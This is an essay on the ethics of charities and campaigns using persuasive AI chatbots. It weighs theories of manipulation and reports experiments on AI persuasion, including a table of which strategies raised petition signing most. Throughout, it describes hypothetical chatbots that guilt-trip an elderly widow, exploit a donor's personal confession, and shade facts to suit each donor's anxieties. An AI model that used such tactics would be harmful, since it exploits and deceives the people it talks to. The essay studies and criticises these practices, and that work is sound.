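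Brown objects most to persuasion that looks like neutral information, which she calls "sneaky". People reasonably assume that a sober leaflet with numbers in it includes everything important. A campaign that openly shames drunk drivers may be objectionable in other ways, but nobody mistakes it for a balanced summary. Brown concludes that agencies communicating about health risks should aim to inform people rather than change their behavior, though they may still make recommendations, such as not smoking.

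One reply is that many people already expect health agencies to try to sway them, as they expect a car dealer to praise his cars. Brown accepts that this makes the practice less wrong. But not everyone expects it, and she thinks misleading someone who expects honesty is worse than being honest with someone who expects a sales pitch.

Another reply appeals to other people's safety. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, a 2022 paper by Oxman and colleagues, notes that societies which value autonomy respect risky choices such as riding a motorcycle, provided they don't harm others or create an undue collective burden. In a pandemic, many ordinary choices do both. Oxman and colleagues accept persuasion if its advantages outweigh its disadvantages. According to Brown, their test for this is that well-informed people should agree with the justification. Protecting others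 is a good reason to restrict what people may do, but a weaker reason to mislead them, because a government can impose an open restriction without distorting anyone's view of the evidence.

Brown's argument is awkward for fundraising chatbots. Everyone knows that a donation appeal is meant to raise money, so a one-sided appeal is not very sneaky. But when a donor asks how much of her gift goes on administration, she wants information, and the chatbot's reply will look like information. The chatbot can switch between appealing and informing in a single message. Under the same-rules view, it could make its case but would have to give her a straight answer, including figures that might put her off.

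### Nudging donors

Most of the nudge debate concerns people's own health and savings. *Nudging Charitable Giving* (von Oldenburg-Ruehle, Engelen and Archer, 2021) asks what changes when the benefit goes to someone else. It argues that several common objections, such as that nudges are deceptive or intrusive, don't apply to nudging as such, and that careful design can avoid the problems. Its answer to the remaining worry, about autonomy, depends on what kind of duty the donor has.

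A perfect duty is a strict one, such as keeping a promise. They think a nudge toward a perfect duty is permissible even if it violates autonomy. An imperfect duty, as the duty to help others is usually considered, leaves people some choice about how and when to fulfill it. They argue that nudges can be the best available strategy for imperfect duties. Supererogatory acts are good but go beyond duty, and a nudge toward them is harder to justify because a person who refuses does nothing wrong.

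Suppose a woman has promised a charity $20 a month and keeps forgetting to send it. A default that takes the payment on the first of each month, with her knowledge, helps her do what she owes. If she has made no promise, she may still have a duty to help somebody, but probably not a duty to give this charity $20 today. A charity that nudges her into giving chooses for her whom to help, when, and with how much. She may then have less left for a cause that she cares about more or that would do more good with the money.

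On this approach, much of the disagreement becomes about how demanding our duties are. Someone who shares Singer's view of famine relief, and thinks the duty is strict, could conclude that violating autonomy is permissible in most fundraising. Ivankovic, in a dissertation on the ethics of nudging, is more cautious. He supports using such influences to make people fulfill duties that a state could enforce, or that it fails to enforce only for practical reasons. He is uncertain how to balance respecting autonomy against relieving poverty in the case of charitable giving.

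People seem to hold charities to looser rules than businesses. *Charitable giving* (2023), a study of how framing affects donations, notes that regulators stop websites from using default settings to collect data they don't need, but that fewer people think regulators should stop charities from exploiting similar biases. The reason may be the method rather than the purpose of the money, since rewording a request leaves the options unchanged, whereas a pre-ticked box changes what happens if someone does nothing. But if a shop's pre-ticked box is wrong because customers overlook it, a charity's is wrong for the same reason, and the difference between rewording and pre-ticking gives no reason to allow it.

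Consent might resolve some of this. For *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, researchers asked people whether they agreed to be nudged, then asked them to donate. People who agreed gave about as much as people who didn't. Those nudged without their agreement reported more resentment of the nudge and more regret about the donation. People who refuse may be more prone to those feelings anyway, so overriding their refusal may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding suggests that a charity could ask permission first without making the nudge useless, and anyone who agrees has waived the same-rules objection to nudging her.

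### From a nudge to a conversation

Most of the differences between a chatbot and a cafeteria display strengthen the case against manipulation. The display is the same for everyone, and a journalist or a suspicious customer can inspect it. A charity's chatbot may have thousands of different conversations, each visible only to one donor and perhaps to the charity.

This makes the publicity test harder to apply. The charity can publish its instructions to the chatbot, but these may not describe what the chatbot does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different messages and keeps whichever produce more of some behavior. The algorithm could settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. A charity that trained a system to maximize donations in this way might be willing to defend its methods without knowing what they were.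 To pass the test honestly, it would first have to read a good sample of the conversations.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, explains why this drift is likely. People have an incentive to move from rational persuasion to more effective but less legitimate methods wherever effective influence is rewarded, including in health and public policy, where the ends may be excellent. He imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and responds to what may well be an unhealthy meal by telling him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal".

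The defense that some influence is inevitable is also much weaker for chatbots. A donation form has to suggest some amount or none, but a charity does not have to start a conversation, and its chatbot does not have to bring up a donor's dead mother because she hesitated. A donor can ignore a default with one click, but refusing a chatbot is harder because it can answer each refusal with a new appeal, and politeness may keep her in the conversation.

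Levy's argument becomes less useful when messages adapt to the individual. A default can work as a recommendation because everybody gets the same one, for reasons that have to do with pensions or poverty. A chatbot might tell a religious man that giving is a sacred duty and tell his accountant neighbor that it is tax-efficient. These statements may both be true, and each man may be getting a reason he cares about. But if the chatbot describes a famine as more or less urgent depending on how anxious each man sounds, its claims no longer reflect how urgent the famine is. Good teachers adapt their explanations to what someone wants to know, but adapting the apparent facts to his weaknesses is manipulation on almost any account.

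On the other hand, a conversation allows forms of respect that a nudge does not. Unlike a cafeteria shelf, a chatbot can tell a person that it is an AI raising money for a charity, ask whether she wants to continue, and tell her what the charity's critics say. Blumenthal-Barby suggests checking whether the person knows that someone is influencing her and how, and what she thinks about it, which a chatbot could do by asking her. So the same-rules view gives no reason to prefer silent nudges to AI conversations in general, and an honest conversation may be easier to defend than a default option.

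### A small manipulation that saves a life

This position is hardest to defend when a trivial manipulation prevents a death. Suppose a man has chest pain and refuses to call an ambulance. His daughter explains that he may be having a heart attack, but he dismisses her. She then exaggerates her crying and says her mother would have been ashamed of him. He agrees to go, and the hospital saves his life.

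A strict opponent of manipulation has to say that the daughter acted wrongly. This position resembles Kant's notorious view that lying is always wrong, and few philosophers accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests it with an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Someone who forbids all manipulation must let the bomb go off if honest questioning fails. An absolute rule is attractive because it keeps people from talking themselves into exceptions, which matters for organizations that are always raising money for something urgent. That gives an organization a reason to adopt a strict policy, but it doesn't show that the daughter did anything wrong.

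Most people who hold the same-rules view would say instead that there was a moral reason not to manipulate her father, but saving his life outweighed it. Because of that reason, she should have arranged a calm call from his doctor if that would have persuaded him in time. She should probably also admit what she did once he has recovered.

In a weaker sense, "excusable" can also mean that she acted wrongly on balance but shouldn't be blamed, because she was terrified and had no time to think. A health agency can't easily use that excuse, because it plans its campaigns over months. If it manipulates people, it has to argue instead that the benefits outweigh the wrong.

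Others think the daughter did nothing wrong, because an emergency like this cancels the presumption against manipulation. That seems to go too far, since it implies she had no moral reason even to prefer the doctor's call. Most of us would think the call better if it worked equally well.

The rules can be the same for everyone and still have exceptions. The emergency justifies the daughter's manipulation, so a cigarette salesman who saw a customer clutching his chest could do exactly what she did, whatever his employer's business. Allowing her manipulation therefore does not give good causes permission to manipulate people.

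But a charity can claim that it faces emergencies every day. Suppose that $5,000 saves a life, and that a manipulative chatbot gets an extra $50 from each of 100 donors. If the daughter may manipulate one man to save a life, why may the charity not slightly manipulate 100 people to do the same? The charity could often find other donors and ask them honestly, but a charity that has already asked everyone it can reach will still have people it cannot help.

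A better answer is that it matters who is manipulated. The father's own life is in danger and the terrorist created the danger, but the donor is a bystander whose judgment the charity wants to use for someone else's benefit, which is most objectionable on the Kantian argument. Someone who accepts this distinction can defend the daughter and still condemn the chatbot, but must also accept that some people will die whom the extra money would have saved. Singer's followers will say that no donor's independence is worth those deaths.

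## Two cases for tighter limits: public trust and machines in public debate

People who want the same rules for everyone ask a charity to behave as well as an honest shop. Others think this asks too little, because a charity can mislead people more easily than a shop, and the people it misleads are less likely to find out. A man who buys bad shoes notices within weeks. If he gives $50 toward medicine for a child in another country, he will probably never learn whether the child received it. He may also be less careful with the charity, since he expects a salesman to exaggerate but assumes that a cancer charity or a health agency has no reason to. And some of the people charities ask for money are old, ill or lonely.

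The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that well-placed trust comes from active inquiry rather than blind acceptance, and that deception damages it more than secrecy does. A donor who asks a chatbot how much of her gift reaches the children is making that kind of inquiry. If the chatbot reassures her without answering, she trusts the charity more but has no better reason to.

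Charities also depend on trust that they did not earn by themselves. The International Broadcasting Trust, a British media charity, warns that a front-page story about a single organization can damage the whole sector. A donor who feels tricked by one children's charity may stop reading letters from the others, which hurts the children they would have helped. Charities therefore have a reason to be strict with one another even about conduct that would be tolerable in a shop. The earlier argument, that their audience is more trusting, could still fit within the same-rules view.

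### Three theories of what fundraisers owe

In May 2015 Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old who had sold poppies for longer than anyone else in Britain, took her own life. Newspapers blamed charities' begging letters, though the coroner found no such link. The Fundraising Standards Board concluded that she had probably received about 3,000 requests for money in a year, and that about a quarter of the organizations she supported had swapped her details with others. Journalists then found telephone fundraisers pressing elderly people for money, including some with dementia.

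In *Fundraising Ethics*, MacQuillin and Sargeant (2018) recount the case and complain that the profession keeps changing its rules after scandals without deciding what makes a practice wrong. They draw several theories from what fundraisers and academics have written, and add one of their own. In *Normative fundraising ethics*, MacQuillin (2022) counted 14 theories or perspectives, but the main disagreement is over whether to protect public trust, serve the donor, or balance the donor's rights against the beneficiaries' needs.

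The first theory, called trustism, holds that fundraising is ethical when it protects public trust and unethical when it damages it. Donor-centered theories put the donor's wishes first. Some fundraisers think this raises more money in the long run, while others think it is the right way to treat people. Another version holds that fundraising should make giving meaningful to the donor, whether or not the fundraiser's charity gets the money.

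MacQuillin and Sargeant noticed that none of these theories gives fundraisers a specific duty to the charity's beneficiaries. Under their rights-balancing theory, fundraisers have a duty to beneficiaries to ask for support on their behalf, and must balance this duty against the donor's rights, such as the right not to face undue pressure. A fundraiser who asks too timidly can therefore fail ethically as well as professionally.

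To compare the theories, suppose a children's charity uses a chatbot to text an 81-year-old widow who gives $10 a month, asking her to give $20. She replies that her heating bill has gone up. The chatbot suggests $15 and mentions the grandson she once told it about. She says she will think about it, and the chatbot answers that hungry children can't wait. When Britain's Fundraising Regulator held focus groups on undue pressure, people objected to fundraisers who used a donor's personal life to make her feel guilty, created urgency or failed to listen. The chatbot does all three. MacQuillin and Sargeant point out that such objections don't settle whether the pressure is unethical, because donors are not the only people with something at stake.

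A trustist has to estimate how the exchange affects public trust. It would look terrible in a newspaper, but it is private, and the widow may be too embarrassed to mention it. If nobody ever finds out, trustism gives the charity little reason to stop. O'Neill's approach seems better here, because the charity doesn't deserve the widow's trust, whether or not anyone else finds out. In practice, a trustist should still worry more about a chatbot than about a rude telephone caller, because the charity has a written record of every conversation and the chatbot has probably treated many other people the same way.

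A charity that serves donors for the sake of long-term income has reason to protect the widow only as far as it values her future gifts. It will take care not to annoy a 35-year-old who might give for decades. The widow is 81 and has fewer years of giving left, so pressing her now might raise more money, unless the charity hopes for something in her will. A fundraiser who puts donors first on principle would stop when she mentioned the heating bill.

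Charities don't always make clear which of these reasons they hold. According to the fundraising website SOFII, when one charity decided to contact only people who had consented, it told the national media that this was right for its donors, and told the charity press that it got better results. If the charity's income fell, only the first would still be a reason to keep the policy.

Donor-centered theories have more trouble objecting to a kinder chatbot. Suppose it never makes the widow feel guilty, but writes to her every morning and asks after her grandson, and she gives more because she looks forward to the messages. She might well say that no charity has treated her better and that giving has never meant so much to her. A fundraiser who objects needs some idea of her interests beyond what she currently enjoys. One test is whether she would still want to give if she understood that the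 charity had set up the friendship to raise money.

Under rights balancing, the charity was right to ask her the first time. The beneficiaries are entitled to have somebody ask on their behalf, but that doesn't mean the charity should keep asking after she has answered. An extra $5 a month seems a poor reason to press someone who has just said money is tight. The case would be closer if she were rich and a famine had begun that week. MacQuillin and Sargeant think guilt may sometimes be acceptable, and perhaps even required, in an emergency appeal, although they expect most decisions to favor the donor. They reject the idea that anything is permissible if it raises more money.

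The weakness of their theory is that it leaves how to do the balancing to further research. The charity also has an interest in the answer. A human fundraiser can hear that someone is upset and use her judgment, whereas a charity with a chatbot has to set rules in advance or let the software decide thousands of times a day. SOFII gives fundraisers the case of a woman with a terminally ill child who tells a caller from a children's hospital that she doesn't want to talk, and asks whether the hospital should call her again later. She may never want to hear from it again, or she may want to help in a year. It would be safer for a chatbot to stop at the first sign of reluctance and let a person decide whether to make contact again.

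The theory also has trouble with large numbers of requests. Each charity that wrote to Olive Cooke could have said that its own beneficiaries deserved to have someone ask on their behalf. Letters and telephone calls cost enough to limit how many people a charity contacts. If an AI conversation costs only a few cents, that limit largely disappears, and charities that each do their duty can together make an old woman's life miserable. Trustism deals with this problem better because it concerns the reputation of charities as a whole.

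### The people in the pictures

Beneficiaries need money, but they also have an interest in how charities portray them, and the picture that raises the most may not be one they would choose. AI-generated images have made this conflict more visible.

Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, explain why aid organizations like these images. A photographer can cost thousands of dollars and take days to organize, while an AI image takes minutes. It can also protect people's anonymity, and nobody has to ask a sick child's parents for consent. But the image generator Midjourney responded to the prompt "doctors help children in Africa" with an elephant as the doctor. They think this predictably results from training software on generations of pictures that show Africa as a place of wildlife and misery. In their view, correcting the datasets would bring only short-term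 comfort, because the real images and the history behind them would remain.

Researchers at the University of East Anglia examined 171 AI-generated images from 17 organizations, including Amnesty International and the World Health Organization. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, often of children. Nearly 70% of the images looked like photographs, and 85% had captions saying that AI had made them.

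The unlabeled images are unfair to donors. The study reported in Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) argues that people may give money because they mistake fabricated evidence for documentary evidence. Labeling an image as AI mostly solves that problem, but it doesn't help the people the image claims to represent. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, objects to stock pictures of starving children and refugees even though the sellers clearly mark them as AI. Buying one doesn't invade a real child's privacy, but people in poor countries still have to live with the impression that they are helpless, and nobody asked them about it. Health Action International, a health campaign group, accepts that budget cuts might excuse using AI, but not the return of old stereotypes.

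Real photographs are not always better. *Assembling a global health image*, a study based on photographers' experiences, found that global health photography increasingly involves staging and re-enacting stereotypical scenes, and argues that proof of consent doesn't show that a picture was made ethically. AI can also spare people harm. Amnesty used AI-generated pictures of police violence in Colombia to avoid exposing real protesters, who might have suffered for appearing in photographs. Amnesty included a notice explaining how it had made the pictures, but critics said they put its credibility at risk, and it quickly withdrew them, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

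The East Anglia researchers found that donors often reject such images because they want an authentic witness, even if that compromises a beneficiary's privacy. Rights balancing helps here, because donors have a right not to be deceived but no right to see the face of a woman who has survived sexual violence. A labeled drawing that survivors have approved respects both the donors and the survivors. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026), published by a British network of aid organizations, similarly advises charities to avoid images that imitate photographs and to let the communities they depict shape the prompts and approve the results. Following this advice may cost money. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,097 people in Britain, in which 69% opposed charities using AI to create fictional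 stories or images of the kinds of people they help.

Convincing fakes can also hurt people whose suffering is real. Novak (2025), in *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, describes Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Strangers decided he was AI-generated, partly because a blanket in his photograph had odd words woven into it. Driver, in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*, reports that after floods in Gaza in November 2026, social media users shared an AI-generated picture of a film crew as proof that the media had staged footage of suffering children. Charities caused neither incident, but every charity that publishes realistic pictures of people who don't exist gives the public another reason to doubt people like Ismail.

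The same duties apply to what a chatbot writes. If it tells a donor about a seven-year-old called Amina who walks three miles for water, she should be real, or the chatbot should say that she is an example. If she is real, her family should have agreed to let the charity's chatbot use her story in messages that nobody at the charity checks before they are sent.

### Counterfeit people

A charity could meet all these standards and still use AI to approach strangers. The strictest position is that it shouldn't, because using machines to persuade the public is objectionable whoever does it.

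Dennett (2023), *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, is often cited in support of tighter limits. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, compares AI systems that pass for human to counterfeit money. Societies punish counterfeiting severely because it undermines the trust they depend on. We naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as a person with beliefs and intentions. Dennett had long called this the intentional stance, and he thinks even experts find it almost impossible to resist. He fears that powerful people, companies and governments will use counterfeit people to exploit our fears and talk us into policies that leave us open to further manipulation. He considers democracy at risk because it needs the informed consent of the governed. He would outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on.

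The comparison with money explains why a good cause would be no defense. Someone who prints $100 bills and gives them to a hospital is still a counterfeiter. One forged bill barely harms a currency, and one charity's fake volunteer barely harms public conversation, but both practices become harmful if everyone with a good purpose may adopt them.

Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog, reduces Dennett's argument to two premises. The first is that we should outlaw anything that risks undermining democracy or freedom, and severely punish those who create the risk. The second is that counterfeit people create such a risk. The first premise looks too broad, since partisan newspapers and television advertising also pose some risk to democracy, and few of us think their owners should be jailed. Dennett therefore needs to show that counterfeit people are unusually dangerous. He argues that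 they are hard to detect and, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce and evolve.

Even if the argument works, it applies only to machines that pass as human. Dennett's own remedy is to require AI to be disclosed, with something like the hidden pattern on banknotes that stops scanners from copying them. If a charity's chatbot begins by saying that it is an AI raising money for Save the Children, the charity is not passing it off as human.

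Someone who wants to ban that chatbot too could reply that people still take the intentional stance toward a chatbot after being told it is a machine, so the widow may still feel rude for ignoring it. This is a good reason for a chatbot not to have a human name or claim to be sad. But it supports a complete ban only if disclosure does very little, and Dennett expected disclosure to help.

A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* asks how Dennett can object to treating chatbots as real, when he spent decades arguing that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs whenever this helps predict what it does. Another replies that he never equated having beliefs with being a person. The political objection doesn't depend on this dispute, because a chatbot might have beliefs in Dennett's sense and still not be a citizen, a neighbor or someone with anything to lose from the policy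 it recommends.

### Whose effort a campaign represents

Another argument is that a cause should be heard in public life roughly in proportion to how many citizens care about it and how much effort they will make for it. The argument applies even to a chatbot that discloses that it is one.

Suppose 200 volunteers campaign to save a local hospital. Each knocks on doors for three hours and talks to ten people an hour, for a total of 6,000 conversations. When residents then contact the council, it learns something about them, and also that 200 people cared enough to give up an afternoon. If an AI conversation costs 10 cents, one person can hold the same number for $600. The residents who respond are just as real, but the size of the campaign no longer shows that anyone except its funder cares.

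*Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, describes a related problem. People are bad at estimating how common an opinion is, and they tend to conform to those around them. Governments and companies have long exploited this through astroturfing (faking grassroots support), for example by paying people to post comments. AI makes astroturfing much cheaper. The same-rules view already forbids it because it is deception. The hospital campaign is a better test of the equal-voice argument because nothing in it is fake.

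A defender of AI canvassing can say that effort was never a fair measure. Retired people have more time to knock on doors than a mother with two jobs, and wealthy campaigns already hire canvassers. Signing a petition is also the signer's own decision, however the campaign reached her. If she has heard good reasons and agrees with them, it seems insulting to give her signature less weight because the reasons came from software.

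These replies weaken the argument without defeating it. Some people have more time than others, but nobody has a thousand times more, as some people do with money. The argument is strongest for petitions and messages to politicians, which are supposed to show what the public wants. It is much weaker against a fundraising chatbot, because donations aren't supposed to show that, and it hardly applies to a health agency that reminds parents about vaccines.

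### Who can afford the best persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their study of expert persuaders that contests that now depend on human motivation and skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. A campaign or fundraising drive with the best system could then beat rivals with a stronger case.

Their experiments on British political issues make this plausible. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had helped choose the issues and had prepared for about eight hours. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. A side with such a system could win over opponents as well as rouse its own supporters.

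*Artificial Influence* lists expertise, money, personal data and legal barriers as factors that might decide who gains from persuasive AI. If companies sell it openly, a campaign may need only money. If the law keeps it off the market, expertise matters more, and influence may shift toward governments and criminals. This is a problem for people who want a ban, because many propagandists would ignore the ban while charities obeyed it.

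The usual reply is that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich rivals. The AI systems in the experiments were Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini models, which anyone can pay to use. The debaters had trained for years, and the professional canvassers received £140 an hour to take part. A village hospice could afford a chatbot but not people with that training or at that rate. On this view, AI lowers the cost of persuasion as cheap printing lowered the cost of pamphlets, and a ban would protect the organizations that can already pay for agencies and call centers.

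For this to work, the systems that small charities can afford must be nearly as persuasive as the best, and large charities must not be able to turn their other advantages into more influence. The first condition is plausible while companies sell their strongest models to everyone, but the second is more doubtful. A large charity using the same model as the hospice has a longer list of donors, more data about each of them and enough money to talk to all of them every month. The experiments compared AI with people, not small organizations with large ones, so they don't show how much these advantages matter. If every charity has a good chatbot, donors may also hear more appeals without having more money to give. Charities would then compete harder for the same gifts, and any that stopped using a chatbot would risk losing donations.

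Critics who want to ban AI canvassing also have to assume either that access will stay unequal whatever we do, or that public debate would be worse even if everyone had the same machine. If they object only that rich groups have better persuaders, sharing the technology or limiting what each group spends on it might meet the objection. The equal-voice argument gives a reason to think that debate would be worse even with equal access, at least in politics.

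Defenders also say that AI could leave citizens better informed. A canvasser may not be able to answer a voter's question about a planning law, while a chatbot can explain the law and answer follow-up questions. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that AI's advantage over human debaters comes from quickly supplying more information. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received two sessions of extra coaching.

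But more information helps people only if it is accurate and fairly chosen, and a chatbot working for one side of a debate can be as selective as the health leaflets that Brown criticizes. It can also make claims faster than anyone can check them, so a voter may give in because she can't answer them all. This objection depends on chatbots continuing to make errors and favor one side. If a chatbot were accurate, cited sources that people could check and presented opponents' arguments fairly, the objection would mostly fail, and critics would have to rely on the argument about equality instead. Defenders, however, can't assume that the small charity's gains come with better information for citizens, because the hospice gets its money whether or not what its chatbot tells people is true.

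## Where mobilization ends and manipulation begins

Someone who accepts AI canvassing in principle still has to decide which conversations are acceptable. A campaign group that only mobilizes its own supporters may still be manipulating them. Whether it is depends on what a manipulator does wrong.

Suppose a chatbot is raising money for flood victims, and a retired teacher tells it about a pupil she once failed to help. When she hesitates to donate, it writes, "You couldn't save him, but you can save these children." The flood is real and her money would help. Many of us would still object to the message, but the main accounts of manipulation differ in how they explain the objection, and one may not support it.

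### Bypassing reason

On the strictest version of one account, influence is manipulation only if it bypasses a person's reasoning altogether, as a subliminal message would. By this standard the chatbot hasn't manipulated the teacher, because she thinks about its message before she decides. But guilt trips and peer pressure wouldn't count as manipulation either, so the standard is too strict.

A looser version counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons as manipulation. It covers the chatbot, but also a man who wears a suit to an interview. Klenk adds that we believe much of what people tell us without consciously weighing it, yet an honest witness doesn't manipulate us.

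Renzo's version is more plausible. He thinks manipulators use a person's reasoning while interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons. She may then do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The teacher has an excellent reason to help flood victims, but it has little to do with her decision if she gives to make up for the pupil.

On this account, manipulation depends on how the influence works, so a kind motive makes no difference. But the goodness of the cause can matter indirectly. A true description of children stranded on a roof gives the teacher a strong reason to donate, while an equally vivid description of a handbag gives her little reason to buy it. Advocates for a good cause can therefore offer people better reasons to act, which leaves them less excuse for bypassing people's reason.

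### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think secrecy is what makes manipulation wrong. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

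Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people often manipulate each other openly. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father spends a weekend telling his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, although she may know what he is doing. Klenk also thinks this view puts responsibility in the wrong place. If influence stops counting as manipulation once the victim notices it, governments may teach the public to spot tricks instead of stopping the people who use them.

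Defenders can reply that Janice's decision is still hers if she knows what her father is doing, because she can allow for it. But noticing an influence doesn't always help us resist it. Klenk describes a marketing expert who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, advertisers show her more and more baby products. She understands why and tries to ignore them, but begins to have doubts anyway.

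What the chatbot hides also matters. The teacher may know that she is talking to an AI being used to raise money, but not that it saved her story about the pupil for when she hesitated. The chatbot hasn't manipulated her if it only has to be open about its aim, but it probably has if it must be open about its method too.

On this account, a kind motive doesn't make secret influence any less manipulative either, because the influence is still secret. The charity could then stop manipulating the teacher by making its method easy for her to recognize. Barnhill's example suggests that this wouldn't always be enough.

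### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers that a manipulator tries to move away from their ideal settings. Our beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the ones relevant to the decision. Our desires should match what we think we have most reason to do. Our emotions should fit the facts and draw our attention to what matters.

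In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill discuss whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and Jack reminds her of this so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her worry is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. The flood chatbot uses the teacher's guilt in the same way. Noggle also counts it as manipulation when a charity appeal fails to mention that a very high percentage of the money goes on overheads, such as large salaries for administrators. Everything in such an appeal may be true, but it leaves out something the donor needs to know.

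Pressure is harder to fit into this account. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone may not cause any false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. Noggle has since developed a broader theory, which he discusses in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), that manipulators get people to make mistakes, including acting against their own better judgment. A chatbot that wears a donor down until she gives money she thinks she should keep would therefore be manipulating her.

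Whether motive matters depends on which standard determines what counts as faulty. Some philosophers, including Noggle in 1996, use the influencer's own standard. Janice's father thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, so by that standard he isn't manipulating her. Under it, a fundraiser who sincerely believed that everyone should feel terrible about floods could make people feel terrible without manipulating them. The most fanatical campaigners would then have the most freedom. An objective standard avoids this and seems the better choice for judging organizations.

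Even by an objective standard, the cause can affect whether an appeal is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about preferring to do something seriously immoral. If Singer is right that we do wrong by not giving to famine relief, then some guilt about not giving is appropriate. How much is appropriate depends on the famine and what the donor could do about it, not on the fundraiser's motives, and someone who gave generously last week has much less to feel guilty about.

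### Not caring about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person reasons to do so. Klenk has since called this indifference rather than carelessness, because manipulators often plan very carefully. A manipulator may say something true and relevant, but would have said something else if that had worked better.

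The same words can therefore be manipulative in one case and innocent in another. In Klenk's example, "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or of an ordinary conversation. Similarly, a charity gives people a reason to help if it chooses a photograph because it shows how high the water rose, but manipulates them if it chooses the same photograph only because it raised the most money in a test.

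This account suits AI because it doesn't require the system to have intentions. Software that keeps whichever messages raise the most money could mention the teacher's pupil without anyone deciding that it should. Klenk suggests comparing a system's message with the one it would have produced if its aim had been to show this person her reasons, and taking any mismatch as evidence of indifference. He admits that the account might classify all generative AI as manipulative, in which case it couldn't separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

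Klenk argues that kind motives don't rule out manipulation. Parents, and officials who nudge people for their own good, may care a great deal whether those people have good reasons to act as they're urged to, but they still manipulate them if they don't care whether their method reveals those reasons. He suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, as with young children. On his account, a charity can care about the teacher and the flood victims and still manipulate the teacher, unless it also cares whether she understands why she should give.

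This largely undermines the claim that a good end can make a method non-manipulative. The strongest form of that claim relies on the influencer's own standard of what is faulty, so it would excuse any influencer who was sincere enough.

### What made people sign petitions

The two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show which methods AI can use to get people to act. They involved 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each used eight real petitions, with ten different petitions across the two, from organizations such as the Woodland Trust, Refugee Action and the civil liberties group Liberty. Participants rated their support for a petition and its sponsor, talked to an AI for about seven minutes, and rated them again. They could then sign on a separate website, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step.

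In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with neutral ones. People also gave the petition's sponsor an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment. In the second experiment, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, signing rose by 19.7 points. It also used some newer models, different instructions and two different petitions, so we can't tell which of these made the effect larger.

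The second experiment also compared eight strategies. For each, the researchers gave the AI different instructions on how to persuade people.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| All strategies combined | Choose freely among the other seven during the conversation | 23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
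| Commitment escalation | Lead her from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | 16.2–20.6 pp |
| Identity labeling | Describe her as someone who acts on her values | 16.2–20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Have her imagine how she would feel if she did nothing | 16.2–20.6 pp |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2–20.6 pp |
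| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the problem | 16.2 pp |

Every strategy increased signatures, and only 7.5 points separated the best from the worst. Issue information produced the fewest extra signatures but changed attitudes the most. Some of the other strategies got people to sign without clearly changing their attitudes.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few points to compare, they could have missed a moderate relationship. But participants' reports of how much they learned support the idea that attitude change and signing have different causes. Attitudes moved more where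 people reported learning more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, while reported learning had no clear relationship with signing.

The likely explanation is that, as noted earlier, attitudes moved mainly among non-supporters and signing rose mainly among supporters. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes moved less because their initial ratings were too high to rise much, and found that this didn't explain the difference. They hadn't planned to compare supporters with others, though, so the comparison deserves less confidence than the overall rise in signing.

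These participants were paid to talk to the AI, whereas a campaign would have to get people's attention first. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and a campaign might have less success with anything more demanding. The researchers also told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade people. On the hidden-influence account, this makes even the factual conversations suspect, although someone an AI keeps encouraging to sign a petition can probably guess that it is trying to persuade them.

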